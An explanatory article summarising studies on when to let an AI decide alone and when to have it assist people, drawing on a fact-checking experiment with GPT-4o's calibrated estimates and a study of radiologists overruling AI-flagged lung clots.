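Letting a person overrule the AI helps only if the person is more likely to be right when the two disagree. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) works out when to let an AI decide alone and when to have it assist a person.

In their experiment, people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and earned a 35-cent bonus for each correct judgement. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true, which had been adjusted to be well calibrated. The researchers used the answers of 1,501 people to measure how accurate people were at each level of the AI's confidence.

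When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added something to what the AI knew. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by simply following it. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide alone in those cases and give the rest to people, along with its estimate. Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on new participants:

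| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide every case with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide every case with one of three estimates (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

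The AI would have scored 73.3% if it had decided every case alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI scored higher, but showing people the AI's estimate in the cases they kept added almost nothing, because the AI was unsure about those cases and its estimate carried little information. When people made every decision, as rules require for exam marking in England, showing them the estimate raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

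People did worse than a confident AI mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to give the AI's estimate its proper weight would add only 0.1. By contrast, the radiologists in Agarwal and Moehring's earlier X-ray experiment mostly gave the AI too little weight. Training that helps one group could therefore do little for the other.

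*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected half of its findings and others almost none. The rate may have fallen because the radiologists had learned how good the AI was or because they had stopped looking as carefully. A hospital could plant errors among the AI's findings to help tell which.

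Later evidence sometimes shows whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, radiologists and the AI both found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots, and not every patient had a second scan. A hospital would have a better basis for deciding which to trust if it recorded these disagreements and had a specialist judge a random sample of them without knowing which conclusion came from the AI.

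The best division of work between people and AI also changes as models improve. For the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access, assuming people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. The model alone would be right 86.4% of the time. Accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people made every decision with its help. Under the best policy, people would decide 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and accuracy would be 86.7%, barely better than the AI alone.

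To use this policy, a university or audit firm needs calibrated estimates, and calibrating them takes many cases with known answers. That is feasible for short exam questions with an answer key, but much harder for essays and complex valuations. Even an answer key can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues examined a random 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.
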